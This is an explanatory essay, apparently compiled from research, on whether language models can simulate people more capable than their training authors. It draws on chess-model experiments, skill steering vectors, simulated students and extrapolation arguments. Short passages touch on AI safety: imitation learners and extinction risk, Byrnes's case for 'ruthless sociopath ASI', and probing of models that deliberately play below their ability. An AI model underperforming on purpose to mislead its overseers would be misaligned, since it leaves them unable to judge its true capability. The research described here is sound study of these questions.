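# Can language models simulate people more capable than anyone in their training data?

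## What "beyond the training data" means for a model that imitates people

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token in a text, where a token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) write this as a conditional distribution $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$, the probability of the next token given the $n$ tokens so far. Developers fit this distribution to an enormous body of text, most of it written by people, by adjusting the model's parameters to make its prediction errors as small as they can. To generate text, software draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

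A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It continues whatever text it receives, and because many kinds of people wrote its training data, it can continue a text as many kinds of people would. Developers then usually post-train the model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the typical case, in which training on dialogues makes helpful and accurate replies more probable and harmful ones less so. According to the paper, this mostly selects and refines one of the characters the base model could already produce.

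An easier way to get a particular kind of text is to write a prompt that such a text would plausibly follow. This is called conditioning, and it narrows the range of likely continuations without changing the model's parameters. Marks and colleagues mention an early assistant that consisted of a base model and a prompt with fourteen sample conversations. An anecdote in *janus simulators*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, shows that conditioning can also improve the quality of an answer. A user asked a model a question and got a poor answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a good one. The model was able to give the good answer both times, but only the second prompt made that kind of answer a likely continuation.

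Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours probable tokens. The usual method raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. For example, if a model gives one chess move 60% and the only alternative 40%, those probabilities are unchanged at temperature 1, but the first move gets about 98% at temperature 0.1. Chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. For example, a model that is multiplying 347 × 28 and has already written 347 × 20 = 6,940 and 347 × 8 = 2,776 only has to predict the sum of the two results.

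### The model and the character

The author or speaker whose words a model predicts is a character, and what the character knows can differ from what the model has learned, so the text a model writes may not show how able the model is. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives an example using GPT-3, an OpenAI model. In the text, Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When Pat is a physicist, the model has Pat predict that they will fall at the same rate. When Pat has never seen the demonstration, the model has Pat predict that the ball will land first, then explains in the narrator's voice why this is wrong. The model produced the correct physics in both cases, but attributed it to Pat only when Pat was a physicist.

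Andreas also built a toy version in which everything about the authors is known. It uses an encyclopedia written by three types of author. Some believe one set of propositions, some believe another, and some believe everything in both, even where the two sets contradict each other. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 ten-proposition articles from this encyclopedia, with no labels for the authors. A linear classifier could still identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for the first type of author, the network produced that type's propositions 89% of the time. The network as a whole did not model the encyclopedia's world consistently, but it could write as any of the three types of author.

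A model also doesn't have to settle on one character at the start. Shanahan and colleagues compare it to someone playing twenty questions who never picks an object and only keeps each answer consistent with the earlier ones. If asked to reveal the object twice, this player may name a different one each time. Similarly, a short prompt leaves open many possible authors of varying ability, and each new sentence rules some of them out. Shanahan and colleagues add that the capacity of the whole simulator is at least the sum of the capacities of the characters it can produce. This claim is about the simulator's range, and it does not settle whether any one character can be more capable than everyone who wrote the data.

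### Three readings of "simulate a very able person"

A request to simulate a highly capable person can mean at least three things. The person may be a *known expert*, a real person whose writing is in the training data, as in a request for a new essay by Bertrand Russell. They may be an *unseen person within the range*, such as an invented winner of a mathematics olympiad, who wrote none of the training data but is as capable as some people who did. Or they may be a *person above the range*, more capable than anyone who wrote the training data.

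A forum post, *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*, considers where the last of these begins. It supposes a model that has made very good use of a small amount of text by people with IQs up to about 160, and asks whether it could extrapolate further, probably to 180, maybe to 200, or perhaps to 220. IQ scores have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If they followed a normal curve all the way out, about one person in 20 million would score above 180, or some 400 people alive today. Only one in 76 billion would score above 200, so we would expect nobody alive today to do so. A simulated person with an IQ of 180 might therefore match a real person who isn't in the training data, while one with an IQ of 220 would almost certainly match nobody. It is also unclear what a score of 220 would mean, since IQ ranks people against each other and there would be nobody at that level to rank.

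Under all three readings, faithful simulation differs from high performance. A faithful simulation reproduces a person's voice, knowledge and mistakes, while high performance requires only good answers. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model whose training ended before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022. Asked for the current champions, it names France, the winners in 2018. The answer is wrong, but it correctly simulates a well-informed person speaking from the standpoint of 2018. Similarly, a model that imitates a weak chess player well has to leave its queen where the opponent can take it about as often as the player does.

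Researchers can check how faithfully a model imitates a known expert by comparing its text with writing by that expert that developers held back from training. A simulated person more capable than anyone in the training data usually has no such writing to compare against, so researchers can measure only the model's performance.

### The ability ceiling and the test of transcendence

The ability ceiling is the performance of the best single source in the training data on a given task. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that training fits a language model to a group of people rather than to one person. It gives the example of a chatbot that can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky equally well. Few people could match it on all three, but a good lawyer may still beat it on the law, so breadth alone doesn't put a model above the ceiling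 on any one task.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned the idea of passing the ceiling into a formal test. Chess makes the symbols concrete. Let $x$ be an input, here the moves of a game so far, and $y$ an output, the next move. There are $k$ sources, which Zhang and colleagues call experts however weak they are. Source number $i$ is a function $f_i$, where $f_i(y \mid x)$ is the probability that this player makes move $y$ after the moves $x$. A reward function $r(x,y)$ scores each move, for instance by the chance of winning that it leaves. The average reward of any player $f$ is then

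$$R_{p_{\text{test}}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{test}}}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim f(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, and $p_{\text{test}}$ is the test distribution, which fixes how often each situation comes up in the test. So the formula averages the reward over the moves the player might make, and then over the situations. Write $\hat{f}$ for the trained model. Transcendence occurs when

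$$R_{p_{\text{test}}}(\hat{f}) > \max_{i \in \{1,\ldots,k\}} R_{p_{\text{test}}}(f_i),$$

that is, when the model's average reward is higher than that of the best single source. The right-hand side is the ability ceiling. The reward plays no part in training, which only fits $\hat{f}$ to the mixture of what the sources do. One can apply the same test to the model at a chosen temperature by putting the adjusted probabilities in place of $\hat{f}$.

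Whether a model transcends its sources depends heavily on $p_{\text{test}}$. Suppose the only sources are a lawyer who gets 90% of legal questions and 30% of cryptography questions right, and a cryptographer with the reverse scores. On an exam with equal numbers of each, both score 60%. A model that gets 80% in both subjects transcends its sources on this exam, but on an exam of legal questions alone it falls ten points short of the lawyer. The test also compares averages, so a model can pass it by giving its sources' good answers more often than they do, even if every answer it gives is one that some source would have given.

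### Why "outside the training data" is ambiguous

Absence from the training data is a poor test of greater ability, because in the most literal sense nearly all text is absent from it. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, searched the 334 billion tokens used to train Pythia, a family of open models, for sequences that the largest of them had generated. They found that 93% of its ten-token sequences appeared nowhere in the training text. The figure was 98% for text that people wrote after that corpus was collected. Chess games diverge just as fast. In the data that Zhang and colleagues used, most positions between move 16 and the endgame occur only once, so even a beginner's blunder on move 30 is probably new.

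A more technical criterion treats each example as a point in a space with one dimension for each number that describes the example. The convex hull of these points contains every weighted average of them. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Prediction inside the hull is called interpolation, and prediction outside it is called extrapolation. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows that with realistic amounts of data, almost no new point lands inside the hull. The paper cites a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull unless the number of examples exceeds roughly $2^{d/2}/d$. For 100 dimensions that is about 11 trillion examples, and a small photograph has thousands of dimensions.

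Balestriero and colleagues found the same in real data. When they used 10 of the 512 internal coordinates of a trained image network, 90% of the test images from ImageNet, a large photo collection, fell inside the hull of the training images. With 20 coordinates, only 26% did, and with 30, only 1%. Since such networks classify new images well, they conclude that this kind of extrapolation is normal and tells us little about how well a model generalizes.

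*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) disputes the choice of space. Compressing the last hidden layer of several image classifiers from 128 dimensions to 4 or 8 barely reduced accuracy, and in the compressed space the vast majority of test images lay inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues had already warned that common compression methods can make points look interior when they are not. They tested this on a set of hypercube corners, none of which lies in the hull of the others, although some appear to in two-dimensional pictures of the set. The disagreement is partly about which coordinates to use, and that choice determines whether the same network is interpolating or extrapolating. Bonnasse-Gahot also found that accuracy was related to closeness to training examples but had no obvious relation to being inside the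 hull.

*Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (Ord, 2024) adds a third category to this two-way division. When the data all lie on a line within a larger space, going further along the line is extrapolation, and leaving the line is hyperpolation. Hyperpolation is sometimes possible. For example, an observer can work out the whole cone of light in a room from the curved edge of a lamp's light on a wall. A chess idea that no one in the data has tried may be hyperpolation, but that is no reason to expect it to be strong.

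Transformers can do more than interpolate between training examples. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) tests a two-layer transformer, a very small network of the type behind current language models, on a task where interpolation provably scores 0%. The network scored up to 100%. This undercuts the argument that the patterns a model has seen limit what it can do because it can only recombine them. It does not show that a model trained on human writing will produce better work than the writers. For large models, it is hard even to tell which inputs are new in kind. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by training a model on stories free of typing errors and then adding typing errors.

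For simulating more capable people, the relevant kind of extrapolation is in ability. Ability on a task can be ranked from worse to better, and an output is beyond the training data only if it ranks above the highest ability in the data. Judging this requires a task with a trustworthy score, which is why chess is so useful.

### A model that has seen only weak chess

Zhang and colleagues took about a billion games played on Lichess, a chess site, and kept only those by players below a chosen rating. Lichess rates players with Glicko-2, which estimates a player's strength from results against other rated players. The ChessFormer 1000 model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, who are weak by club standards. Its training text included each game's moves and final result, but not the players' ratings, the board positions or the rules of chess.

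The first case is a known expert, which here means only a particular member rated 950 whose games are in the data. Success would mean predicting that member's moves in new games, including blunders, and the ceiling would not matter. An unseen person within the range might be an invented player of strength 990. The player and every game would be new, but the player's ability would not exceed the range in the data.

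To simulate a person above the range, the model would have to play clearly better than a 1000-rated player over many games. One brilliant move is not enough, since a player rated 900 sometimes finds a move a grandmaster would choose. Zhang and colleagues had each model play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess engine, at three reduced levels, and counted a game as lost if the model failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. ChessFormer 1000 passed its ceiling, reaching a rating of around 1500 at a temperature close to zero.

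The model's 1500 rating does not show that it simulated a player rated 1500, because it might instead play like someone rated 1000 who has stopped blundering. One could test this by comparing its moves with those of real players rated 1500, whose games the rating cutoff kept out of training, to see whether it makes the same mistakes.

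## How a model estimates the ability of the person it is predicting

The chance of a bad chess move depends on the player's strength, so a model predicts moves better if it can estimate that strength. Even when games come without ratings, as ChessFormer's training games do, the moves are evidence of how strong the player is. Suppose half the players are weak and blunder on 10% of their moves, while the other half are strong and blunder on 1%. Before a player's first move, the best estimate of the chance of a blunder is 5.5%. If the player then blunders, they are ten times as likely to be weak as strong, and the best estimate for their next move rises to about 9.2%.

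More generally, let $x$ be the text so far, $y$ a possible continuation and $a$ the author's ability. Then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_a P(a \mid x)\, P(y \mid a, x).$$

Here $P(a \mid x)$ is the probability that the author has ability $a$, given the text $x$, and $P(y \mid a, x)$ is the probability that an author with that ability would continue the text with $y$. Training favours keeping track of the author's ability because this reduces prediction errors, even though nobody programs the calculation into the language model.

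The same estimate can make a model perform below its ability. A model may have learned how strong players handle a position but give their moves a low probability because the game so far looks like beginners' play. The model's own mistakes can have the same effect, since they become part of the game.

Something similar may happen in programming. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, gave models unfinished programs in which they had swapped one operator for another. A single potential bug cut one 2-billion-parameter model's pass rate on the tests by more than 50%. The model may have been imitating a careless programmer, but a planted bug also makes a program harder to complete correctly. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) gives a case in which GPT-3.5 completed code with the same bug as the original. The model may have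 memorized that bug, because buggy versions of public code often stay in the training data alongside the corrected ones. To separate these explanations, a researcher has to change the model's estimate of the author while leaving the code unchanged.

### Reading and changing a chess model's estimate

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small networks, one with 8 layers and 25 million parameters and the other with 16 layers and 50 million. Both learned only to predict the next character in 16 million Lichess games, written as text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the lowest level of Stockfish, which is rated about 1300 on Elo, the usual scale of chess strength.

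Karvonen first looked for an estimate of skill with a linear probe, the kind of classifier Andreas used to identify types of author. It reads a model's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. Probes identified the contents of each square of the board with 99.6% accuracy. For skill, Karvonen began by training a probe to predict White's rating between turns 25 and 35, and its average error was 150 points. A probe on an untrained network had an average error of only 215, because most of the players had ratings between 1550 and 1900 and even a poor guess was usually close.

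Karvonen therefore had the probe tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050, a task whose results are easier to interpret. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger network and 69.3% of the time on a randomized copy, so training added about 21 percentage points. The randomized score is well above 50% because even random weights preserve some information about the moves.

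A probe can find information that a model never uses, so Karvonen also changed the activations and watched how the model played. The skill vector is a direction in the model's activations that tracks the ability of the player it is predicting. To build it, Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games by highly rated players, did the same for 2,000 games by low-rated players, and subtracted the second average from the first. If $p$ is this vector and $x$ now stands for the activations at some layer, the changed activations are

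$$x' = x + \alpha p.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. A positive value shifts the activations towards those of strong players, and a negative value towards those of weak players. If the change is too large, the model produces illegal moves and random characters, so Karvonen used settings that kept more than 98% of moves legal.

Each version of the model then played 5,000 games against the lowest level of Stockfish, with a draw counting as half a win. Some games began from the normal starting position and others after 20 random moves.

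| Network and start | Unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

By the standard Elo formula, adding the vector raised the larger network's strength by about 23 rating points from the normal start and about 230 after random moves. The likely reason is that a game with 20 random moves looks like one between very weak players, so the model was predicting bad players' moves until the vector partly corrected its estimate of their skill. When Karvonen ran the skill probe on 4,000 such games, it classified 99.4% of them as low-skill. Even with the vector, the model won far less often after random moves than from the normal start. Strange positions may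 be harder for it whatever skill it estimates the players have.

The vector elicited ability the model already had, since nothing in the procedure taught it chess. The small gain from the normal start supports this reading. The average game in the training data had a rating of 1690, while the larger network's score against Stockfish implies a strength of around 1450, though the gap is only approximate because the rating scales differ. If the model was already predicting players better than itself, a higher estimate of their skill would require moves it could not find. Karvonen also reported the best of several settings, which may overstate the gain of under three percentage points.

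A model that underestimates the author's ability therefore performs worse than it could. Correcting the estimate by changing the model's activations can raise its performance only up to what the network can already do. The same limit should apply to a prompt that presents the author as an expert.

### Giving the model a rating

Some later chess models don't have to work out the player's strength, because they receive it as an input. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes one called Allie. A separate token for every possible rating would leave very few games to learn each one from, and the model would have no way to know that 1500 is closer to 1505 than to 2000. Allie instead learns one vector for weak play and one for strong play, and mixes them to represent a rating $k$:

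$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{3000-k}{2500}.$$

A rating of 500 gives the weak vector alone, 3000 gives the strong vector alone, and 1750 gives an equal mixture. The formula can also take 3500 as input, but the training data contains no games that show how a player with that rating should play.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chess model set to a low skill level stops representing what is happening on the board or still represents it but uses the information differently. They studied Maia-2, a network that predicts human moves at 11 levels, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest level but switches to the best move at some higher level. Probes trained to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular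 piece, had an average accuracy of about 96%, which barely changed from level to level. When Maia-2 leaves a piece to be captured at the lowest level, its activations usually still contain the information that the piece is under threat.

Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into moves and holds 8.2% of the parameters. They trained a separate version for each of 71 concepts. In the lowest rating band, this raised the share of positions in which the model chose the best move from 14.4% to 82.8%. The share still reached 80.0% when they trained the new layer only on activations from the highest level. In another test, they left the weights unchanged and amplified internal features associated with the relevant concept, which raised the share to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they amplified randomly chosen features.

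These figures come from positions that Maia-2 already solves at a high rating setting, so the experiment could recover only moves that the model was already able to produce. It also tested only concepts that a program can compute from the current board, and the results may differ for long plans. Within these limits, the rating controls how Maia-2 uses its knowledge, and lowering it removes little of that knowledge.

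### Playing someone weaker

Maia-2 can play badly on request because it trained on millions of moves by weak players, each labelled with a rating. Chatbots are often worse at imitating less capable people. Teachers could practise on simulated pupils, and exam writers could use them to test questions, but only if the pupils make believable mistakes. In *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use the term "competence paradox" for the problem of making a broadly capable model behave like someone who knows only part of a subject. The model's fluency can hide how unrealistic its errors and way of learning are.

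In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that plays a six-year-old and gives iron's melting point as 1,538 degrees Celsius. They also told Qwen-2.5-14B, an open model, to act as a student who is good at mathematics and then as one who struggles. On a set of school word problems, the model scored 92.5% as the good student and 91% as the struggling one.

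Dong and colleagues attribute this to post-training, which makes helpful and correct answers the default. Their remedy runs the model twice at each token, once with the student prompt and once with an ordinary assistant prompt, and exaggerates the difference. If $z_{\text{student}}$ and $z_{\text{default}}$ are the scores that the two runs give to the possible next tokens, the model samples from

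$$\operatorname{softmax}\big(z_{\text{student}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{student}} - z_{\text{default}})\big),$$

where softmax turns scores into probabilities. With $\alpha = 1$, the struggling student's score fell to 31.5% and the good student's only to 90%. With $\alpha = 2$, the scores were 11% and 75.5%, so the stronger setting also damaged the student who was supposed to do well. The problem also varies between models. Olmo-3.1-32B, another open model, scored 19% as a struggling student with no amplification at all.

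A convincing simulation of a weak student should find the same questions hard as real students do, as well as score low. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, tested this on 631 multiple-choice questions from a national mathematics assessment in the United States, which publishes the share of students who answered each one correctly. They had each of ten models play a class of 300 students at four levels of proficiency, and compared the simulated success rates with the real ones. Asking a model directly what percentage of students would get a question right was almost useless, with correlations between about −0.14 and 0.14. The simulated classes did much better, and those run by weaker models often did best. Gemma-2-27B, which could answer 74% of the questions itself, reached a correlation of 0.78 for the oldest students, while Qwen2.5-32B, which could answer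 93%, reached 0.51.

Acquaye and colleagues suggest that a model can simulate people who find problems difficult only if those problems are also difficult for the model. A weak model's answers may therefore reflect its own difficulty with questions that children also find hard, more than a simulation of a struggling student. The comparison also doesn't separate ability from model family. Llama-3-8B could answer 81% of the questions and Gemma-3-27B 83%, yet Llama's correlations were about 0.43 while Gemma's were above 0.70.

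An earlier comparison supports the same conclusion, with exceptions. He-Yueya, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Psychometric Alignment*, estimated how hard each question was for real people and for simulated people, then correlated the two sets of difficulties. In mathematics, the correlation between two groups of real students was 0.93. The best correlation from prompting was 0.58, with the small Llama-8B, while GPT-4 scored 0.20. But on a test of which words toddlers can say, Llama-70B did better than Llama-8B.

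Even when a simulated class struggles with the same questions as real students, it tends to make different mistakes. Acquaye and colleagues found that the most popular wrong answer in the simulated class matched the most popular one among real students for only 31% to 47% of questions, against 20% to 25% by chance. Real novices also repeat their mistakes because they don't notice them. *BEAGLE* (2026) reports that ordinary simulated students repeated the same type of error in 7.8% of runs, compared with 86.2% for a system designed to enforce novice behaviour. The paper treats 86.2% as realistic because it falls between the rates for the ordinary simulation and an older rule-based one that repeats errors mechanically. That is a weaker standard than a measured rate for real students.

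Training on student data is another possible fix. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, found that fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) worked much better than prompting in real mathematics tutoring conversations, though the results were still limited. Quesen (2026), in *If AI struggles to simulate a struggling student*, tried to generate reading-test answers at chosen ability levels. A small fine-tuned model cited evidence from the passage in 70% to 100% of its answers at levels where students should rarely do so. Prompting a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did not produce realistic weak answers either.

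A model that struggles to play a weak student may not find it as hard to play a very able one, because post-training makes the first task harder and the second easier. In both cases, an instruction in words is an unreliable way to set ability.

### One ability or many

A rating treats ability as a single number, and so do the statistical models behind many exams. In the simplest of these, the Rasch model, a student of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $b$ correctly with probability

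$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

A student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and a student with a higher $\theta$ has a better chance on every question. He-Yueya and colleagues took real students' answers and shuffled each student's right and wrong answers among the questions. Every student kept the same total, but the question difficulties in the shuffled data had a correlation of only 0.07 with the real ones. A simulation could therefore match a person's overall ability exactly and still get different questions right than the person would.

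For this reason, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Embracing Imperfection*, did not use a single setting. They used 40 past exercises from each of 100 programming students to record which concepts each student had mastered. A language model then predicted how the student would approach a new exercise and what mistakes they would probably make. It wrote a solution and revised it until it matched the prediction. They report a 100% improvement in the accuracy and realism of the simulations.

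Inside chess models, too, one rating appears to control many separate things. The final layers that Jiao and colleagues retrained for one concept did much better on positions involving that concept, but mostly did worse than the original layer on positions involving other concepts. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studied Maia-3, which mixes a weak and a strong vector much as Allie does. Litman switched off each of its 128 attention heads, the parts that move information between squares, and measured how much this affected particular moves. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the heads that mattered most lay deeper in the network. The average shift was 0.88 of a layer for knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once, and 0.29 for the best alternative moves in knight-fork positions. So a single input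 changes the computation by different amounts for different moves, although where a computation happens doesn't measure how good the resulting move is.

The evidence for language models is indirect. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) used trivia questions to find a direction in the activations that predicts whether a model is about to answer correctly. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters. The direction also predicted success on questions about cities, famous people's birth years and simple sums, but it did little better than chance on mathematical word problems. Models may represent competence at facts and at reasoning separately, or success on a long problem may depend on steps the model has not yet written when the activations are measured. The direction concerns the model's own chances of answering correctly, and models may represent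 a character's ability differently.

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, study something closer to a person's ability, though that person is the user rather than the author. They built an expertise vector from the difference between claims of expertise that name no subject, such as having studied "this topic" for years, and statements by self-described beginners. Adding the vector made models write answers at a higher reading level. In a separate test in which models screened job applicants, adding the vector raised the share that Gemma-2-2B would hire from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 24.8%.

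A vector that isn't specific to any subject can therefore affect quite different tasks, which suggests that part of what models represent as expertise is general. But the activations also lined up more closely with the vector when the user's profession matched the question, as when a developer asked about code, so the model doesn't treat a person as equally expert in everything. Fuentes and Mueller measured how complex the answers were but not whether they were more correct, so raising a general expertise setting might make a model use longer words in its mathematical answers while still making the same mistakes.

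## What a perfect text predictor would do if asked for work no human has produced

The chess and student experiments used models of limited ability, so they don't show what a much better predictor could do. A perfect predictor is a model that has minimized the pretraining loss, which is the average of $-\log q(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the text so far, $y$ is the token that actually came next and $q(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gave it. This loss is lowest when $q(y \mid x)$ equals the real frequency with which $y$ follows $x$ in the kind of text the model learns from.

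A perfect text predictor matches how often each continuation follows a prompt in human text, so it would continue familiar prompts as people do, including their mistakes. But this definition doesn't cover a prompt that no human text contains, such as the opening of a correct proof that nobody has found, because there are no frequencies to match. The output then depends on how the model generalizes from the text people did write.

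### The case for extrapolation

In March 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, that next-token prediction might never surpass human performance. Sutskever disagreed. He said one could ask a good enough network what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Perhaps no such person exists, he said, but the network could probably work out how they would behave. When Patel asked where the insight would come from, Sutskever said from the data of regular people.

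This argument depends on four assumptions. First, predicting text well must require a model to learn about whatever produced the text, which for human writing includes people's thoughts, feelings and ideas. Second, the model must represent people by characteristics that vary, such as insight or patience, and not only as a collection of separate authors. Third, it must be able to set those characteristics to a level that no real author reached and still work out what the resulting person would write. Fourth, the prompt must make that person a likely author. Sutskever mostly defended the first assumption, and expected the extrapolation in the third to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

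Karvonen's skill vector and Allie's mixture of weak and strong play support part of this argument, since ability is adjustable in both. Neither shows that a network can work out what a player stronger than those it was trained on would do. The whole argument also depends on models generalizing well, and when Patel interviewed Sutskever again in November 2025, they discussed why humans generalize better than models.

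### Tasks where prediction is harder than writing

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting text can require more ability than the people who wrote it had. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote the line "8,633, 89, 97" chose the two primes and multiplied them. A model that reads from left to right is given 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict 89. Multiplying very large primes is still quick, but factoring their product is extremely hard, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect a GPT model to manage it.

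Hash functions are another example. They turn a text into a scrambled string and are designed to be hard to reverse. Anyone can write a list of hashes, each followed by its original text, by choosing the texts first and applying the function. Predicting each text in that list from the hash before it requires reversing the function.

Ordinary writing can also be harder to predict than to write. Scientists run an experiment and write down what happened, while a model has to predict the result. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) gives a medical example, credited to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors record the histories of patients with a new disease they don't understand. A bat farmer arrives with a cough and later develops a fever. The doctors only have to record the fever, but a model that reliably predicts it needs something like a theory of the disease.

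A similar argument uses games between chess engines that people have posted online. Predicting Stockfish's moves well requires playing better than any human, so human ability doesn't limit what a model can learn from internet text. But this argument doesn't show that a model can surpass the most capable source in its training data, because Stockfish is one of those sources.

Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay objected to its claim that the training task is harder than being a human, because people also face tasks that nobody does perfectly. Yudkowsky endorsed the more modest claim that training on such a task doesn't guarantee that a system will end up only as competent as a human. One commenter added that we can infer little about the prediction error a particular system will reach from the lowest error possible. The argument therefore removes one reason to expect models to stop at human ability,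 but doesn't show that any given model will exceed it.

### Whether the character gains the predictor's ability

A predictor's extra ability appears in its output only when the hard answer is also the likely next text. In the list of primes, the correct factors are the likely next text, so a perfect predictor given a new product in the same format would write them, even if no person could find them from the product alone.

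In the medical example, a model that has learned how the disease develops will continue a new patient's history correctly. But if the prompt is the opening of a review article, the best prediction is an article by a doctor who doesn't understand the disease, so the model's theory won't appear in it. A user might still recover some of the theory by inventing many patients, changing one detail at a time and comparing the predictions.

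Yudkowsky also compares a model to an actress who knows someone well enough to predict which mistakes they will make. She makes those mistakes when she plays the person, but she isn't necessarily as prone to error herself. The comparison explains how a predictor can be more capable than its character, but Sutskever's conclusion requires a character who is more capable than every author in the data. Accurate prediction can work against this, because a perfect predictor repeats errors it could have corrected, and a model that only reproduces its sources provably can't outperform the best of them.

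The difference between a predictor's internal abilities and its output also matters for safety. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. They respond to six arguments against this view and note that most involve a story about a subroutine inside the learner.

### Too few examples at the top

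If IQ follows a normal curve, about one person in 44 scores above 130, one in 740 above 145 and one in 32,000 above 160. Raising the threshold from 130 to 145 cuts the number of possible authors by a factor of 17, and raising it from 145 to 160 cuts it by a factor of 43. *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* (slang for runaway self-improvement) argues that this scarcity limits extrapolation. It compares the problem to Hollywood films about geniuses, in which the characters make predictable mistakes because their writers are less intelligent than the characters are supposed to be.

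A model can extrapolate some effects of greater ability more easily than others because they appear as trends in ordinary people's writing. More capable people solve familiar problems faster, make fewer mistakes and reliably do things that others manage only occasionally. But a more capable person may also solve problems that nobody below their level ever solves, and then combine these new abilities in unexpected ways. If they had grown up among equally capable people, they would also have had better teachers and books. The training data contains no examples of these effects, and according to the post they are likely to matter more than speed and accuracy.

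The Rasch model from the previous section shows what a trend can and can't provide. Suppose the best living mathematician has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem, which corresponds to an ability 6.9 units below the problem's difficulty. Someone 9 units more capable would have a chance of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2.1}} \approx 89\%.$$

A model could learn this curve from ordinary people and estimate how often the imaginary mathematician would succeed. But the curve doesn't contain the solution, so to write what the mathematician would write, the model has to solve the problem itself. According to the post, a simulated person also can't do more computation per token than the network does, although written reasoning can spread the work over many tokens.

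The post also considers how to go further once simulated people reach an IQ of about 240. They could write a new internet's worth of text, and developers could train a larger model on it. The author assumes that these people need 2.4 times as much computation as someone with an IQ of 100, and that the larger model needs 2.4 times as much text, so producing the text would take about 5.8 times as much computation as simulating the writing of today's internet. IQ is not a measure of computation, so the figure is only illustrative. The plan works only if the simulated people are as capable as the prompt claims, because otherwise the larger model would learn from the previous model's mistakes.

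### Byrnes's objections to imitation

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that imitation can take a model far beyond human data. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes claims that when a current model writes something skilful, it is almost always because people would write it in similar circumstances. Byrnes illustrates this with guesses of how likely a model is to write a correct proof of a difficult theorem at each stage of training: $10^{-50}$ before training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

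Pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 powers of ten by which the chance of success rises, but for almost none of the rise in percentage points, and a user would notice the difference between 0.1% and 30%. The example also concerns a proof that the pretrained model can already find once in a thousand attempts, so it doesn't show where a proof would come from if imitation gave the model practically no chance of writing it.

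In a later essay, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Byrnes (2026) points out that humanity went far beyond its starting data by inventing language, science and industry with nobody to copy. In a comment below the essay, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models inside a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, and predicts that models like today's would not make comparable progress.

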